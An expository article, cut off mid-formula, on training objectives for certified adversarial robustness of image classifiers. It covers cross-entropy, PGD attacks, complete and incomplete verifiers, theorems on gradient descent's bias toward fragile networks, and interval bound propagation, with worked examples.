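# Training objectives for certified adversarial robustness in neural networks

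## What a robustness certificate is and how it is measured

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a given input below a stated size can alter the class that a machine-learning classifier picks for it. Interest in such proofs dates from about 2013, when researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test scores fail on images altered too faintly for a person to notice. Many defences followed, and better attacks defeated a good share of them. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern as a game of cat and mouse. A proof rules out any successful attack, including by methods not yet invented, for the input and size of change it covers. Ordinary training rarely produces a network that allows a useful proof, so much of the research has gone into the training objective, the quantity that an optimiser minimises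 when it sets the network's weights.

### Scores, probabilities and the standard loss

A classifier takes an input, here usually an image, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a toy example in which the logits for a picture are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

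Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, and if it shows a dog, the loss is 2.30. Minimising this loss amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the examples are independent, the model's probability for all the training labels is the product of its probabilities for each one. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the cross-entropy losses, so the weights that minimise the sum also maximise the likelihood.

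Robustness depends on the logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. A positive margin means a correct prediction; for the chicken it is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. Training directly on the error count does not work, because the count jumps from one to zero as the margin crosses zero and is flat everywhere else. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the optimiser cannot use it to improve the weights. Cross-entropy is smooth and has a usable gradient. With respect to the logits, that gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. In the example it is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), so a step of gradient descent raises the chicken's logit and lowers the other two.

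A little algebra puts the same loss in terms of margins alone. Write z_j for the true class's logit minus the logit of a rival class j. Then

cross-entropy = log(1 + Σ_j exp(−z_j)),

where the sum runs over the rival classes. The chicken's margins of 1.2 over cat and 1.9 over dog again give 0.37. The loss falls whenever any z_j rises, and the bounds below rely on that.

### Perturbations and how to measure them

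An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda causes a classifier to label it a gibbon. The threat model defines "slightly" by specifying a perturbation set S, which contains every change δ that the adversary may add to the input. Usually S contains all changes whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation radius.

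Most papers use the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ radius of ε lets the adversary change every pixel independently by up to ε. The allowed inputs form a box around the original. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 radius limits the change to the image as a whole, so the adversary can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

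Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually read these values rescaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 2/255 therefore allows the adversary to move every colour value up or down by as much as two steps. A radius of 8/255 allows eight steps, about 3% of the full range, which researchers in this field consider large. Radii in different norms cannot be compared directly. Moving all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 excludes that change but allows the adversary to shift one colour value by half its range.

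### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the inputs as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to let the adversary move first and to minimise the average of what results:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, E for the average over inputs x with labels y, and L for the loss, typically cross-entropy. The inner maximum is the robust loss. With cross-entropy, a robust loss below log 2 (about 0.69) at an input is already a certificate, because the true class then has more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so the prediction stays correct.

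The trouble lies in computing that maximum, since the loss is a highly irregular function of thousands of input values. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for it step by step:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) ).

Projected gradient descent starts from a point in the allowed region, often a random one. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every coordinate by a step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies Π, which returns any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside. It repeats these steps for some number of rounds. The loss at the final point is the adversarial loss, which adversarial training minimises in place of the true maximum.

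Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the maximum loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Their adversarially trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs against the strongest attacks in their tests. This is good evidence about attacks that follow gradients, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss that no such attack reaches.

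An attack evaluates the loss at one allowed input, so its result can never exceed the maximum over all of them. A verifier approaches the maximum from the other side. For each rival class j it computes a number that z_j provably never falls below anywhere in the perturbation region. Because cross-entropy falls as the margins rise, inserting these lower bounds into the formula gives a value at least as high as the loss at any allowed input. This is the verified loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out both approximations, which together give

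adversarial loss ≤ robust loss ≤ verified loss.

Suppose an attack on the chicken picture brings the margins down from 1.2 and 1.9 to 0.4 and 1.0, while a verifier can prove only that they stay above −0.1 and 0.5. The adversarial loss is then 0.71 and the verified loss 1.00, and the robust loss is between them. The attack does not change the model's prediction, but the verifier cannot certify it. An objective built on the adversarial loss may fail to account for worse perturbations. One built on the verified loss does push the robust loss down, but it also penalises the network for slack in the bound, even where that slack corresponds to no real weakness.

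### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier must be sound, meaning that any prediction it declares robust is robust. An incomplete verifier computes a bound that may be loose, so a prediction can be robust even when the bound is below zero. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, use the term false alarm for the same event in ordinary software analysis, where a tool flags a correct program because it overestimates what the program can do. Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample.

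Completeness takes a lot of computation because networks have nonlinear parts. Most networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive value (active) and replaces a negative one with zero (inactive). If every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network becomes a linear function plus a constant, and the search for a counterexample under an ℓ∞ threat model becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. But N ReLUs have up to 2^N such patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast on every instance. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer and a single output.

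Strictly speaking, NP-completeness applies to deciding whether a counterexample exists, because a correct guess of which ReLUs are active can be checked quickly. Proving that no counterexample exists is a co-NP problem, as *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows for classification under ℓ∞ perturbations. Researchers mostly call both problems NP-complete. The hardness result concerns the worst possible network, so particular networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, since many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter. Certified training can also steer a network away from the hard cases.

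Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes step by step. The verifier first bounds the input of every neuron over the perturbation region. A ReLU whose input keeps one sign is linear there, while one whose input may take either sign is unstable. The verifier encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines and derives a lower bound on the logit margin. A positive bound proves robustness, and an input in the region with a negative margin disproves it. If the verifier finds neither, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. The verifier repeats this for every undecided case. The procedure must end, because the network is linear in each case once every unstable neuron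 has been split.

The running time depends on how early the verifier can settle each case. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a toy network in which one choice of first split eliminates a whole branch immediately, whereas another forces further splitting. The running time also depends on how quickly the verifier can compute bounds. Wang and colleagues included the case constraints in fast bound calculations on graphics processors, and their verifier ran up to a thousand times faster than earlier ones that solved a linear program for each case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that methods of this type still took the top places in that year's contest.

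Certificates fall into three families. One propagates bounds through the network's layers. Another adds random noise to many copies of the input and uses how consistently the network gives the same answer to derive a safe radius that is valid with high probability. The third limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch a change in its input, so that the margin at a single point determines a safe distance.

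### What a certificate promises, and how to score it

Neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A network trained with aggressive data augmentation may be very hard to fool but offer no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because a formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but it is not usefully robust if that distance is tiny. Certified training needs both wide margins and a network on which some verifier can show that they are wide.

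A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The true label is unavailable when the model is in use, so a certificate can apply to a wrong prediction. If the model confidently classifies an image of a dog as a chicken, a certificate guarantees that it will classify every nearby image as a chicken too.

The usual scores are computed on a labelled test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness at radius ε. The true share of correct and robust predictions is usually infeasible to compute, but it is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under an attack.

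The experiments repeatedly use four image datasets. MNIST contains 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64-pixel images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a typical network for it takes about 150,000 input values per image, about fifty times as many as for CIFAR-10.

Ladner and colleagues report scores for six convolutional networks produced by a recent certified training method. Each network was tested on 10,000 images, and the verifier, a branch-and-bound tool called α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image. All radii are in the ℓ∞ norm.

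| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
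| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Both scores are much lower at the larger radius. The last column shows the images on which the verifier ran out of time, which count as uncertified even if the network is robust on them. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's. But because some images are undecided, true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide one, so the wide network may well be the more robust of the two.

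## Why maximum-likelihood training gives weak guarantees

Cross-entropy depends only on a network's logits at the training points. Suppose two networks give identical logits for every training image, but one keeps its predictions throughout a wide region around each image while the other changes them a tiny distance away. Their losses are equal, so maximum likelihood gives no reason to prefer the more robust network. Training also tends to produce poor robustness, because the gradient shrinks early and gradient descent can favour fragile solutions.

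### The gradient fades while the boundary is still close

With two classes there is a single margin z, and cross-entropy reduces to log(1 + exp(−z)), known as the logistic loss. Its derivative with respect to the margin is

−exp(−z) / (1 + exp(−z)) = −(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model gives the true class. The gradient has size 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.23 at a margin of 1.2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights carries the same factor, so an example that the network classifies confidently has almost no influence on the next update.

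Brau and colleagues show that a network can classify an image confidently even when the image is very close to the decision boundary. They mapped the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin at that image is 10.2, so the two-class formula gives a gradient of about 0.00004. Even if all nine rival classes trailed by exactly 10.2, the total would be only about 0.0003. Yet the decision boundary is about 0.07 away in ℓ2 distance. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, moves each value by about a third of a step on the 0–255 scale.

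For comparison, Brau and colleagues mapped a network with a limited Lipschitz constant around the same image. Its certified radius there is 0.24, more than three times the ResNet's distance to the boundary. By the formula that converts margins into radii for such networks, its margin is only about 0.34. A large margin is therefore poor evidence of robustness unless something limits how steeply the margin can fall. (Cross-entropy has a different weakness in Lipschitz-limited networks, which a later section covers.)

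One image and one network can't show how typical these distances are, but the fading gradient follows from the formula and affects every network trained this way. Longer training does not obviously help, because the optimiser can lower the loss without moving the boundary. For example, multiplying all logits by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes every logit margin ten times larger, which lowers the loss at each correctly classified point.

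### Gradient descent can prefer the fragile network

Even when the gradient is tiny, its direction determines where a long training run ends. Usually many settings of the weights classify the whole training set correctly. An algorithm's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is its implicit bias, and many researchers credit this bias for the good test accuracy of large networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that it can also lead to non-robust networks even when robust ones fit the data just as well.

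Their theorem concerns two-layer networks of the form N(x) = Σ_j v_j · ReLU(w_j·x + b_j), which predict one of two classes by the sign of N(x). Training minimises the logistic loss, or a close relative, by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky had established where this leads. Once the loss is small enough, the weights grow without limit and the loss tends to zero, while the direction of the weight vector θ approaches a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of this problem:

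minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point,

where the label y_i is +1 or −1. These conditions, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, are the constrained counterpart of a zero derivative, and a point can satisfy them without being optimal. For a linear classifier, the solution is the boundary farthest from the data, so one might expect a robust network here too. But in a two-layer network ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights rather than how steeply the output changes with the input, and keeping one small need not keep the other small.

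Vardi and colleagues consider m nearly orthogonal training points of length √d in d dimensions. No two points are more than 2√d apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations much longer than √d. A network can come within a constant factor of this limit by giving each training point its own neuron, which is active at that point and inactive at the others. Only that neuron then affects the output near the point. If no two distinct points have an inner product above c·d, flipping the sign of the output at a training point takes a perturbation longer than (1 − c)√d/4.

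Gradient flow does not find this network. In every network that satisfies the optimality conditions, subtracting a single vector from the positive training points and adding it to the negative ones changes the predicted class of every point. The vector's length is at most a constant times √(d/m). If the points are close enough to orthogonal, m can grow in proportion to d. The vector's length then stays bounded, while the size of perturbation that the robust network tolerates grows with √d. The theorem holds for any width and any initialization from which training reaches a small loss. It assumes that each class makes up a fixed share of the data and that m is at most roughly d divided by three times the largest inner product.

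That size limit excludes most real datasets, and the theorem covers only the training points. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions for data that form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, where all members of a cluster share a label. They assume that k is not too large, which allows roughly √d clusters if the centres point in random directions and the noise around each centre is about as long as the centre. Given at least k·ln²(d) training examples, every network to which gradient flow can converge classifies new examples correctly with high probability. But one fixed perturbation, of length order √(d/k), changes the network's classification of almost all of them. A network with one neuron per cluster is also accurate, and changing its classifications takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. When the clusters are tight,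 even a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, withstands perturbations of order √d.

Frei and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier. Let the centres μ_q be orthogonal with length √d and labels y_q, and let the score be f(x) = Σ_q y_q μ_q·x / d. The score is +1 or −1 at each centre, matching its label. Subtracting (1/k) Σ_q y_q μ_q from a positive centre lowers the score by 1/k for each of the k clusters, so it falls from 1 to 0, but the point moves only √(d/k). With 100 clusters, that is a tenth of √d. The linear classifier is sensitive to the directions of all the clusters, whereas the network with one neuron per cluster reacts only to the nearest cluster, so its tolerance does not shrink as k grows. The networks that gradient flow finds are nonlinear but share the linear classifier's weakness. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes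 the same failure as neurons learning averages of features, and finds that gradient descent reaches a network about √k times less robust than another available network.

The harmful perturbation depends on the data and hardly at all on the particular network. This is consistent with the common observation that an attack made for one real network often works on another. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues also found that their perturbation changes the predicted class of almost all examples in datasets much larger than the theorem allows. However, the proofs cover only two-layer networks that sort nearly orthogonal data into two classes, a very different setting from a deep network trained on photographs.

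The bias also depends on the architecture. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study similar clusters, scaled so that the K centres have length one, and replace the ReLU with a polynomial version. For inputs of length one, a neuron with weights w then outputs

ReLU(w·x) · cos(x, w)^(p−1),

where the exponent p is at least 1 and p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. A larger p shrinks the response to inputs that point away from w. This encourages each neuron to line up with a single cluster instead of the average of several. Min and Vidal compare the classifier built from averages with the one built from individual centres. Perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K defeat the averaging classifier, while the other withstands anything up to nearly √2/2, half the distance between two centres. For K = 100 the two radii are 0.10 and 0.71.

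Those guarantees apply to classifiers that Min and Vidal constructed by hand. They conjecture that training reaches these classifiers when p is at least 3 but not too large, and they support this with a partial theory and experiments. They also cite earlier work on linear regression in which the implicit bias helps robustness. So the theorems on fragile networks apply only to a particular loss, algorithm, architecture and kind of data. They show that a network can have zero training loss and excellent test accuracy and still be avoidably fragile, but not that maximum-likelihood training always produces fragile networks.

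### Predictive features that a small change can reverse

In the cluster examples, an accurate and robust network exists, but training doesn't find it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a case where no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x_1, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is tiny.

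With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time, and it predicts the label better than x_1 does. A model trained to maximise likelihood will use the weak features because they help to predict the label.

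An ℓ∞ adversary with radius 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and their average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule that an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε can shift a linear score w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so imperceptible changes to each coordinate add up.

Nonlinear classifiers have the same problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has at most 19δ accuracy under this attack, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% under attack. When the adversary shifts the weak features of an input with label +1 and x_1 = +1, the result has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary input with label −1 and x_1 = +1. The classifier therefore gets the attacked input right, by answering +1, exactly as often as it gets the ordinary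 one wrong. Ordinary inputs with a wrong x_1 make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with overall error of at most δ errs on at most δ/0.05 = 20δ of them. Since x_1 is correct on the other 95% of inputs, these contribute at most 0.95 × 20δ = 19δ to accuracy under attack. Attacked inputs with a wrong x_1 cannot raise the bound, because getting them right requires errors on the much more common ordinary inputs where x_1 is correct.

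The training objective determines which features a linear model uses. Tsipras and colleagues compare two objectives for a support vector machine, here a linear classifier with a unit-length weight vector. For η of at least 4/√d, minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% accuracy under attack. Minimising the robust loss gives 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack, for any radius below 1, because the classifier then relies on x_1. They saw a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST, where ordinary training put weight even on weakly predictive pixels but robust training did not. For losses that are linear in the features, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) likewise attributes the entire trade-off to non-robust features.

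Researchers disagree about whether real images force such a trade-off. Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification do not conflict in theory if inputs from different classes are far enough apart, which they consider a mild and realistic assumption. The weak-features model violates this assumption because its Gaussian noise makes the two classes overlap. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfect robust classifier may exist for a given dataset, but note that an ordinary network may still rely on fragile features. If it does, the choice of training objective matters even when a perfect robust classifier exists.

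### A strong adversary can reverse the learning signal

The obvious remedy is to minimise the robust loss instead. This loss can be computed exactly for a linear model, and the calculation shows a new problem at large radii.

Let an input be a single number x, with mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and let both classes be equally common. A linear model has the score wx + b, so its margin on an input with label y is y(wx + b). The adversary can lower this margin by exactly ε|w|, which makes the robust logistic loss

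R(w, b) = E[ log(1 + exp(−y(wx + b) + ε|w|)) ].

Start at w = b = 0, where the model gives each class a probability of one half, and raise w slightly. The logistic loss has slope −1/2 at a margin of zero, and the average margin after the attack changes at the rate E[yx] − ε = 1 − ε. The slope of the robust loss is therefore

−(1 − ε)/2.

Without an adversary, the slope is −0.5, and gradient descent increases the weight as it should. At ε = 0.9 the slope is −0.05, so it has the right sign but a tenth of the size. At ε = 1.1 it is +0.05, and gradient descent pushes small positive weights back to zero. Gradient descent also pushes small negative weights towards zero, because the slope there is −(1 + ε)/2.

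Larger weights do not help either. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average value of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The logistic loss φ(u) = log(1 + exp(−u)) is convex and decreasing. Write U for the margin after the attack. Since the classes are equally common, b drops out of the average, and for ε ≥ 1

E[U] = w − ε|w| ≤ (1 − ε)|w| ≤ 0.

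It follows that

R(w, b) = E[φ(U)] ≥ φ(E[U]) ≥ φ(0) = log 2.

The constant model w = b = 0 has a loss of exactly log 2, about 0.69, so no linear model does better. For ε above 1, every other linear model does worse.

This outcome is reasonable if every input is exactly at +1 or −1, because at ε = 1 the adversary can move both classes to zero, where no classifier can tell them apart. But the robust loss can also favour the constant model when a good robust classifier exists, as in the weak-features model. With several features, the slope of the robust loss for a small positive weight on feature j alone is −(m_j − ε)/2, where m_j is the average of y·x_j. This average is η for a weak feature and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for x_1. At ε = 2η the loss therefore increases with a small weight on a weak feature and decreases with a small weight on x_1, as desired.

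When ε rises to 0.95, the classifier that follows the sign of x_1 still classifies 95% of inputs correctly whatever the adversary does, since x_1 is +1 or −1 and a change of 0.95 cannot flip its sign. But 0.95 exceeds every m_j, so the argument from Jensen's inequality applies again, and the constant model, which is right half the time, has the lowest robust loss. With weight w on x_1, the correctly classified inputs have a margin of only 0.05w after the attack, while the misclassified 5% have a margin of −1.95w, and the logistic loss penalises large mistakes heavily. Tsipras and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of the weight vector, so that it cannot shrink to zero.

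In deep networks, the provable bounds used in place of the robust loss usually overestimate what the adversary can do. Training on them can therefore resemble training against a larger ε. Networks trained on interval bounds can also collapse to constant outputs, as a later section describes.

### Training on attacked inputs does not produce certificates

Adversarial training avoids loose bounds by using attacks to estimate the robust loss. The resulting networks resist attacks far better than ordinary ones, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about most of them. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained seven-layer convolutional networks on inputs found by ten PGD steps, to serve as teachers for certified networks. He measured their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and then ran a branch-and-bound verifier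 on the first 500 test images of each dataset, with at most 600 seconds per image. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and all radii are in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy (500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
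| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier certified six of 500 images. It certified 64.4% of the same images on a network with the same architecture whose training also used provable bounds, even though that network was slightly less accurate under attack, at 70.7%. TinyImageNet is the exception, with about half as many predictions certified as survive the attack. Its small radius cannot fully explain this, because the verifier certified nothing on ImageNet64 at the same radius.

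*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports a similar gap for two adversarial training methods, even on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, where both networks keep about 99% accuracy under attack. It gives the certified accuracy of all these networks as "≈0", but that figure comes from only the first ten test images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. With zero successes in ten trials, the true share could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, so De Palma's results on 500 images are much stronger evidence.

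Unstable ReLUs cause much of the difficulty. Suppose the input to one ranges from −1 to 1 over the perturbation region. The tightest straight line above the ReLU on that range rises from 0 to 1, so at an input of 0, where the true output is 0, the upper bound is 0.5. Later layers multiply such errors by their weights and add them up across neurons, so the lower bound on the logit margin can be negative even when the true margin is well above zero. Branch and bound removes these errors by splitting neurons, but each split can double the number of cases.

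The adversarial loss does not directly reward keeping neurons stable across the whole region, because the optimiser evaluates it at one perturbed version of each image, where every ReLU is either active or inactive. Adversarial training still produces some stability as a side effect. Mao and colleagues fed 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image through networks trained on MNIST and counted the neurons that switched between active and inactive. Adversarially trained networks had far fewer of these than ordinary networks did. Certified training reduced the number further, in one comparison at a radius of 0.1 to about a third of the figure for an adversarially trained network. A reduction from 60 unstable neurons to 20, for example, lowers the worst-case number of cases a verifier must check from about 10^18 to about a million.

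An image without a certificate may still be robust, so the true share of correct and robust predictions for De Palma's CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. The attack results and the consistent losses that Mądry and colleagues found suggest that the share is near the top of that range. But this evidence concerns known attacks, and there is no proof of robustness for almost any individual image.

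## Training on interval bounds

Certified training replaces the attack in adversarial training with a verifier, so the optimiser minimises an upper bound on the robust loss instead of a lower one. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of an attack missing a misclassified image. They ran PGD for 200 steps from ten random starting points around a handwritten eight, with a radius of 0.1, and the network still classified the worst image as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within that radius that the network classifies as a two.

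Whether a loss underestimates or overestimates the true worst-case loss also affects which weights training finds. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, point out that an attack-based loss is too low wherever the attack fails, so minimising it can lead to weights that merely defeat the attack. A loss based on a provable bound is too high wherever the bound is loose, so training tends to move away from weights that make it loose.

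### From an input box to a bound on the margin

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. Under an ℓ∞ threat model it starts from a box in which each input coordinate ranges from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. Two vectors describe the box: its centre μ, which is the original input, and its radius r, which has ε in every position. An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. Fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form, and they change the two vectors as follows:

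μ becomes Wμ + b, and r becomes |W| r.

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. The absolute values appear because, in the worst case, each input to a neuron moves in whichever direction pushes the output furthest, so positive and negative weights of the same size widen the interval equally.

Activation functions are simpler to bound. The ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule works for any other nondecreasing activation, such as the sigmoid.

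Take a network with two inputs, x = (0.5, 0.2), and a radius of 0.1. It has two hidden units, h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2), and there are two classes. The margin of the true class is h_1 − h_2. The rules give these intervals:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x_2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| h_1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
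| h_2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Margin h_1 − h_2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 |

Both hidden units stay positive throughout the box, so the ReLUs leave their values unchanged. The clean margin is 0.4, and IBP gives a lower bound of 0.0 on the margin over all allowed perturbations. Certification requires a positive bound, so IBP does not certify the network on this input.

An affine layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one, so the calculation takes about as much compute as two ordinary forward passes. The method also works for other norms. For an ℓ2 radius ε, the radius of a first-layer neuron is ε times the Euclidean length of its weight vector, and later layers use the interval rules. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the interval for x_1 + x_2 would have a radius of about 0.14 instead of 0.2.

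### The verified loss

The last step inserts the lower bounds on the margins into the cross-entropy formula. If m_j is a proven lower bound on the margin z_j over rival class j, then

verified loss = log(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j)).

This value is at least as high as the robust loss because cross-entropy depends only on the margins and falls as they rise. Wong and Kolter (2017) proved this bound for every loss with these two properties, including the hinge loss, in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*.

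With two classes, the sum has one term. In the example, the clean margin of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.513. The lowest margin any perturbation can produce is 0.2, as shown below, so the robust loss is 0.598. The interval bound of 0.0 gives a verified loss of log 2, or 0.693. This overstates the robust loss by about 0.095, slightly more than the 0.085 that the perturbation adds to the clean loss.

Gowal and colleagues describe the same calculation through worst-case logits, in which the true class takes its lower bound and every rival takes its upper bound. Bounding the logits separately can make the margin bound looser. Suppose the last layer computes 2h_1 for the true class and h_1 + h_2 for the rival. The margin is still h_1 − h_2, but the worst-case logits are 1.0 and 1.4, which gives a bound of −0.4 instead of 0.0. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last layer's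 weights, so the shared h_1 partly cancels before they apply the interval rules. This produced a small but consistent improvement in their experiments. They also found that cross-entropy led to better certified accuracy than a hinge loss on each margin.

With more than two classes, the computed loss can exceed the true worst-case loss even if every m_j is exact, because the perturbation that minimizes one margin may not minimize another. Suppose the example has a third class with margin z_2 = 0.8 − h_1 + h_2, and let z_1 be the original margin. Each margin can fall to 0.2, but the other is then 0.6. The highest loss at any allowed input is 0.862, while using 0.2 for both margins gives 0.970.

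In practice the training objective often includes the clean loss as well:

κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · verified loss,

where κ is between 0 and 1. Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and lower it during training while they raise ε from zero, a schedule that the next section explains. The mixture puts more weight on clean accuracy, but for κ above zero it is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the robust loss.

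### What the gradient changes

Write the two-class bound as m = c − r, where c is the centre of the margin's interval and r its radius. The derivative of the verified loss with respect to any weight w is then

−(1 − p) · (∂c/∂w − ∂r/∂w),

where p is the probability that the softmax assigns to the true class at a margin of m. The first term in the second bracket raises the centre, much as ordinary training raises the clean margin. The second reduces the radius, which shrinks the region of outputs that the bound treats as reachable. One gradient step therefore works on the label and on the width of the interval together.

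In the example, both hidden units are active throughout the box, so the radius is simply

r = ε Σ_j |v_j| Σ_i |w_ji|,

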